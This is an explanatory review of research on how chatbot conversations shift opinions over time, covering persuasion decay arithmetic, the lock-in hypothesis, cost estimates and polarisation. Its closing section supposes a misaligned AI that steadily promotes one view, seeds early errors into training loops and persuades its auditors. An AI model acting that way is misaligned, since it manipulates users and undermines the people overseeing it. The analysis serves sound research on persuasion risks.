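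The trials Mitchell and colleagues list lasted between three and twelve weeks and mostly measured feelings and relationships rather than political opinions or moral judgments. One recorded ChatGPT users' loneliness and how much they socialised over four weeks, and others looked at dependence or at how close people felt to a companion chatbot. The closest evidence on opinion comes from two trials. In Kalla's eight-week trial, a secretly slanted chatbot had almost no effect on views about one policy. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a flattering chatbot left people no surer of their views than a neutral one did. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies from 2024 and 2026 of changes in real users' ideological views, but they class this kind of work as observational, so it can't establish what caused a change.

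They want their colleagues in language technology to measure how people change, with tools such as the questionnaires psychologists already use for general values like openness to change. They also want collections of conversations, possibly donated by users, that follow the same people over long periods. Finally, they want training to take long-term effects into account, since current methods reward the reply a person likes at the time.

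The same behavior can mean different things depending on how it is spread over time. Someone who mentions dark thoughts ten times in one evening may be exploring the subject, whereas ten mentions in ten weekly conversations could be a sign of real trouble. A classifier that assesses each conversation separately, as Sharma and colleagues' did, would miss the second pattern. Similarly, one request for a verdict on a quarrel means little, but if a user stops offering her own view over six months of such requests, her values may be changing.

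Asking people to fill in questionnaires for months is expensive, so some researchers want to estimate the answers from what people write. Mitchell and colleagues support this but caution that a program may pick up features of the text that have little to do with the person's state of mind. Opinions are also hard to infer from text that a chatbot helped to write, because a change in wording could come from the tool. In experiments, writing assistants altered essays far more than they altered the writers' opinions.

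Longer records would still have the problem of self-selection unless something other than users' own choices, such as a ban or an outage, determined who had access to a chatbot. Italy, for example, blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. Researchers could compare regular opinion surveys from Italy and its neighbours to see whether the answers diverged during those weeks. They would probably not detect much, since far fewer people used chatbots then, some Italians could get round the block, and four weeks without a chatbot may not undo an opinion that it helped to form.

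A staggered launch is more promising, because it adds exposure instead of briefly removing it. A company releasing a new model could give it to a randomly chosen tenth of its users some months early, and survey them and a similar group still using the old one on politics and moral questions before and after. This would measure how the new model's effect differs from the old one's, but not the effect of using a chatbot at all. With hundreds of thousands of people in each group, the study could detect a shift of a fraction of a point, far smaller than any experiment described so far could have found.

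## From single conversations to change in a whole population

The fear that chatbots could change what a society thinks rests on the inference that if one conversation moves one person's opinion a little, many conversations with many people should move public opinion a lot. The size of that change depends on four quantities: how many people have such conversations (exposure), how far each conversation moves them, how much of the shift lasts (retention), and how consistently the shifts point in the same direction. These multiply, so the total is small if any one of them is close to zero.

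Suppose a campaign gets one adult in ten to talk with a chatbot about a policy. In the British contest between AI and expert persuaders, a conversation with an AI moved people by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained about ten months later. At that rate, the average adult would move 1.3 points on the day, of which 0.2 would remain about ten months later. A rival campaign that reached half as many people with an equally persuasive chatbot would halve these shifts.

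### If people keep coming back

Many people use chatbots repeatedly, so the shifts could build up. In the simplest model, each conversation moves a person by s points, and a share r of her accumulated shift survives until the next one. Her total shift is s after one conversation, s + rs after two, and s + rs + r²s after three. Because r is less than 1, the total approaches s/(1 − r) but never exceeds it.

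About a third of the effect remained after a month in the American election experiment, so r is about one third for someone who has one conversation a month. With s = 12.9, her total shift would be 12.9, 17.2 and 18.6 points after one, two and three conversations, and would level off at about 19. Years of monthly conversations would move her only 50% further than the first one did. The shift would reach 19 points only right after a conversation, and would fall to about 6 by the end of each month.

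The ten-month result gives a very different limit. If a 12.9-point shift shrinks by the same proportion every month and reaches 1.9 points after ten months, r is about 0.83 and the limit is 74 points. That is impossible for anyone who starts in the middle of a 100-point scale, because they can move only 50 points.

Neither value of r fits all the evidence. With r at one third, almost none of the effect would remain after ten months. With r at 0.83, most of it would remain after one month, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 40% did. A curve that passes through both results falls by 60% in the first month and then by about a tenth of what remains each month.

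| Assumed fading | Points left after 1 month | Points left after 10 months | Total after 12 monthly conversations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds lost every month | 4.3 | almost none | 19 | 19 |
| 17% lost every month | 10.7 | 1.9 | 67 | 74 |
| 60% lost in the first month, then about 10% a month | 5.2 | 1.9 | 48 | 62 |

The last row uses the most realistic curve, and its total is still very large because small effects that fade slowly add up. The slowly fading part of the effect therefore matters more than the fast early loss, and researchers know less about it. The 1.9 points could plausibly be between 0.4 and 3.3, which would put the limit in the last row between 34 and 119.

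All three rows assume that the tenth conversation moves a person as far as the first, which must fail at some point because it produces impossible totals. It is more sensible to assume that each conversation closes a fixed share of the gap between the person's position and the chatbot's. If a person starts at 50 and the chatbot argues for 100, a first shift of 12.9 points closes about 26% of the gap, and each later conversation closes 26% of whatever gap remains. The total shift then levels off at about 17 points when r is one third and 33 when r is 0.83. These limits depend on the decay curve and on whether the effects of repeated conversations add to each other.

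### What researchers have measured

Researchers have usually measured the decay curve at only one or two points per experiment. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those remained five weeks later. Averaged over three related questions, however, 57% of the effect remained. This one experiment therefore gives two values for r, 0.38 and 0.57, for which the simple formula gives limits of 21 and 30 points.

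Older research on news also found that effects fade quickly and then level off. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that about half the effect of partisan media disappears within ten days and the rest lasts for up to a month.

For some beliefs r may be close to 1, in which case the simple formula gives no useful limit. Doubts about conspiracy theories hardly faded over two months, and Teng and colleagues report the same for moral judgments over two weeks. They suggest that a chatbot can fit its arguments to a person more precisely than a human can, which makes the arguments harder to forget. Tailoring can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots in the political experiments also responded to what each person wrote, and most of their effect faded.

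It is harder to find out whether the effects of repeated messages add up. In 2017, Baum and colleagues tried to do so for partisan news by surveying 7,393 Americans up to three times, a week apart. In the first two surveys, participants read short articles for or against legalising marijuana, or about grocery shopping. The researchers concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic number of people. Such a test has to show whether an article moves people who have already read one as much as it moves people who haven't. That means estimating the difference between two small effects, which takes about four times as many people as estimating one effect equally precisely. The few earlier experiments that Baum and colleagues review found that a second exposure added less than the first, or nothing.

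Chatbots move people much further than articles do, so the test should be feasible for them. Researchers could randomly assign people to a persuasive or a neutral conversation in one month and again in the next. If the shifts add, people who had two persuasive conversations should differ by about 17 points from those who had none. If the second conversation only restores what had faded, the difference should be about 13 points. The British contest reliably detected a gap similar to the 4 points separating these predictions, the AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters, with about a thousand conversations by the debaters.

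Nobody seems to have tested how repeated conversations with a language model affect users' opinions and moral judgments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list this among the things future work should test, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that no study has systematically examined how repeated interaction affects people's reliance on language models.

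The nearest attempt is *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 Italians each talked to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The topic was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments from 1 to 100. Most people's ratings stayed in the same part of the scale, and people who trusted AI more reported changing their minds more.

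This is weak evidence that repetition does little. The experiment had no control group, and participants gave their first rating only after the first conversation, so that conversation's effect can't be measured. A drift of a few points in one direction would also have left most people in the same part of the scale. Kalla's eight-week trial did have a control group and found an effect near zero, but its slanted chatbot argued only when one policy came up, so the trial could not show what twenty conversations on that policy would have done.

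### The lock-in hypothesis

Users also influence models, because developers train new models on what people write and on which answers they prefer. The arithmetic so far leaves this out by treating the chatbot's position as fixed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this influence creates a feedback loop. A model learns common beliefs from people and repeats them to people who see it as an authority. Those people become more certain of the beliefs, and the next model learns them again. The paper calls the end state lock-in, where one set of beliefs dominates, the alternatives nearly vanish, and contrary evidence has little effect.

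Their mathematical model can be illustrated by a village whose people all want to know the depth of a lake. Each villager takes a rough measurement every day, and they all consult one AI adviser, which forms its own estimate by combining theirs. Each villager then combines the adviser's estimate with her own measurements. The model is Bayesian, so everyone gives more weight to estimates held with more confidence. The villagers mistakenly treat the adviser as an independent source, when its estimate already includes their own, and the adviser makes the same mistake about the villagers. As a result, they all count old measurements again on every round as if they were new.

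The outcome depends on how much the adviser trusts each villager's estimate (λ₁) and how much each villager trusts the adviser's (λ₂), where a value of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that a group of N − 1 villagers and one adviser locks in a false belief whenever (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1.

That product is the factor by which confidence is multiplied on one trip from the villagers to the adviser and back. New measurements add the same amount of confidence every day. If the factor is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially and soon outweighs the new measurements, so errors in the earliest measurements determine what everybody ends up believing. If it is below 1, recycled confidence shrinks on each trip and the new measurements outweigh it. In the researchers' simulations, every group settled on a wrong number when the factor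 was 1.1, and the groups approached the true number when it was 0.9.

With a hundred villagers, both weights need only be above 0.1. With a hundred million users, the condition looks almost trivial to meet, but Qiu and colleagues warn against that reading because people tend to give each person less weight as a group gets larger. If the adviser treats all its users together as one source, each user has a weight of 1/(N − 1), and the condition reduces to λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the model more than their own evidence. Training on human feedback probably lies somewhere between these cases, and Qiu and colleagues do not estimate either weight from data.

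The villagers also never talk to each other, never learn that they are counting things twice, and cannot check the adviser. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking, and abilities that models acquire without learning from people, could pull a real society away from lock-in.

They then replaced the numbers with opinions written in ordinary language. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played members of the public. Another copy played an authority that read all their opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then updated their views. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her own ideals by not retiring in time. Opinions on that topic started out divided, with an average near the middle of the scale, but after 200 rounds nearly all were close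 to one end. On each of the four topics, opinion finished near one extreme or the other.

The result mostly shows that the loop can work in words as well as in numbers. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and gave them no new events, friends or other sources. A language model playing a person may also be persuaded more easily than a person would. Some simulated people moved towards hedged, moderate statements instead, and how often this happened depended on the model.

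Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in about 838,000 WildChat conversations from one year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics or religion in users' messages. They reasoned that if the loop exists, this variety should fall over time, and should start to fall faster whenever a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one.

Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. There was more support for the prediction that new versions would reduce variety. On the researchers' main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three dates when WildChat switched versions, though some of their other measures gave weaker or contrary results for one of the dates. When they followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for other differences, all six measures pointed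 towards a loss of variety after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed around the same dates. A new version may also have been better at certain tasks, so people used it for a narrower set of things. The measure also reflects variety in what people ask about rather than in what they believe, so it could fall if users asked about abortion more often and euthanasia less, even if nobody changed their mind about either.

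### Too few conversations

Sceptics doubt that persuasive conversations will ever be common enough to matter. Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's total effect depends on both how many people see it and how far it moves each of them, and that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. The most popular content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An advert that moves ten million people by 1 point therefore has a larger total effect than a chatbot that moves 100,000 people by 12.9 points.

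People's attention is also limited. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and two colleagues expect AI mostly to reinforce existing habits, which for many people include avoiding politics. The conversations that produced the large effects in the British contest typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that the researchers behind the earlier British experiments think such long, information-heavy conversations may be the hardest thing to reproduce outside a study. They also think there is a limit to how far people's beliefs will shift.

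Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading a voter, who has to receive a message and then accept it. They assumed that an unskippable YouTube advert would have 1% of the effect it has in a survey, or 0.05 percentage points a month later. At $50 per thousand views, each persuaded voter would cost $100.

To estimate the cost of persuading people with a chatbot, the researchers ran adverts through Meta, Facebook's parent company, inviting people to talk to one. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or about $3.68 each including computing costs. If 5% of those people stayed persuaded, the cost would be $74 per persuaded person. Offering people $1 to chat lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48.

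Chatbots look cheaper on these figures, but the comparison assumes that adverts keep only 1% of their survey effect in the real world and that chatbots keep all of theirs. The 12 experts whom the team consulted gave a median estimate of 14% for adverts. At that rate, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14%, they would cost roughly $340 to $530. The team chose its assumptions so as not to understate the risk from chatbots, and says the result may overstate how well they work. Chatbots may keep more of their effect with people who seek out a conversation, but those who came through Meta engaged less than the paid survey participants did. Hedrih (2026) points out in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that participants knew they were in a scientific study, which may have made the chatbot seem more neutral than a campaign's would.

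Getting enough people to talk to a chatbot is a further obstacle. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advert, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing the advert to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, again with no discount, 57,000 votes. Newer models would win somewhat more votes, since Chen and colleagues later found chatbots about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video on the same immigration question, but more persuasive arguments wouldn't make more people click on the advert.

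Rival messages reduce the total effect further. If two campaigns with equally good chatbots reach the same voters, their effects roughly cancel out, as those of competing adverts do now. News experiments reviewed by Baum and colleagues also found that opposing arguments can undo the effect of repetition.

### Assistants that people already use

The arguments about cost apply to campaigns that must find an audience, but the company behind a popular assistant already has one. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, who come to it with their own questions. A slant in its answers costs nothing to deliver, and no rival campaign can reply in the same conversation.

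A slant shared by several assistants also doesn't cancel out. Most of the larger models lean slightly left in audits, so a user who switches between them may meet much the same slant. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that even if rival campaigns had equal access to the most persuasive models, they could still depend on the few companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. Nyhan and colleagues worry more that governments that control AI development could build their preferred account of events into a model.

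This reply is weakest on the size of the effect. GPT-4o's unprompted summaries of little-known events moved readers about 2.5 points more than Wikipedia's accounts did, a barely significant result. If one adult in five gets such an answer on the same subject every month, and a third of each shift remains a month later, then by the formula those people would settle at a shift of 3.75 points just after each answer and 1.25 just before the next. The average shift across all adults would be between 0.25 and 0.75 points. If opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, about 1.6% of people stand on each point near the middle of the scale. The shift would therefore move between 0.4% and 1.2% of people across the middle, turning a 50/50 split into one between 50.4/49.6 and 51.2/48.8.

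Such a shift could decide a close referendum, and a poll of a thousand people, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, would not detect it. It would not amount to a change in what a society values. By the comparison Tappin recommends, the effect is also zero if a web search would have moved people just as far. But the calculation covers only one subject. A model with a broad slant could move opinion slightly on hundreds of subjects at once, and nobody has tested whether small shifts on related subjects reinforce each other.

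### A moved average, a narrowed range and a wider split

"Changing public opinion" can mean three things, and polls that report only averages detect just one. For example, five people might rate a policy at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80.

| What happens | Their ratings afterwards | Average | Distance from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 50 | 60 |
| The average moves | 25, 40, 55, 70, 85 | 55 | 60 |
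| The range narrows | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 40 |
| The split widens | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 80 |

Experiments have produced all three changes. Chatbots instructed to argue for one side move the average opinion, and chatbots with a consistent slant would too. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot narrowed the range of opinions, and autocomplete made essays by Indian and American writers more alike. Flattering chatbots widened the split in opinions in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, though other studies of flattery did not find this.

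Repeating the same message to everyone can widen a split in opinion. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. With repetition, people who were well disposed towards scientific authority found the messages easier to read and became more likely to support action, while people who distrusted it found them more tiring and became less likely to. The messages did not come from a chatbot, but the result is a reason not to assume, as the simple formula does, that each repetition pushes everyone the same way.

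These changes can also offset each other. An assistant that gives everybody the same account of a strike but sides with each user in a quarrel may narrow the range of opinion about the strike and widen it about the quarrel, so the average spread of opinion over many questions might hardly change.

The lock-in hypothesis concerns a narrowing range of views, and Qiu and colleagues treat this loss of variety as an early sign. The loss matters because people with unusual views often notice what others have missed. Qiu and colleagues do not think personalised assistants would solve the problem, because a model that learned separately from each user would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their mathematical model, a single user and her own assistant can still lock in a false belief if λ₁λ₂ > 1, which requires at least one of them to trust the other more than itself. Users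 would then diverge from each other as each became more fixed in their views, which would look like a wider split in opinion.

### A system that pushes one way

A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could aim to spread a particular view. It could then combine advantages that campaigns have only separately. It would already have an audience, and every copy could promote the same view for years. It could wait until a user was undecided and, unlike an advert, adjust its approach to what the user said. In the lock-in model, nobody prefers a particular outcome, and chance errors at the start determine which false belief wins. A misaligned system could deliberately introduce early errors that favored its view, and models trained on its users' writing might then pass them on.

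Researchers have tested some of this, but in every case people chose the aim. Models can persuade when instructed to, and slanted writing assistants and chatbots have changed the views of people who mostly didn't notice the slant. Choosing each reply by its predicted effect made open models more persuasive. The bookselling chatbot swayed fewer people when told to hide its purpose, though. Even over eight weeks, Kalla's secretly slanted assistant had almost no effect.

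No experiment has tested a model that slants its answers on many subjects for months, or one that forms a persuasive aim without being told to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that a misaligned system could try to influence the people who audit it. It would need to persuade only a few dozen people. The cost of adverts and the public's lack of interest in politics limit how many people a persuasive message reaches, but they would not protect auditors. The persuasion experiments recruited members of the public instead of auditors, and these participants had no special reason to be on guard and no special training in spotting a slanted case.

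*Risks from AI persuasion*, a post on an online forum, raises the possibility that the larger danger doesn't require misalignment. Developers might solve alignment in the narrow sense that systems do what their users ask, while people still lack the judgment to stop persuasive systems from doing harm. Steady pressure on people's opinions could then come from a government, a company or millions of users who ask to hear that they are right.

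Researchers could extend Kalla's design to test the steady push by randomly giving some volunteers an assistant that leans mildly one way on every subject with a political side. They could then survey the volunteers each month on subjects they had and hadn't discussed with it. Afterwards, they would have to tell the volunteers about the lean and try to reverse any change, which would mean correcting months of answers.
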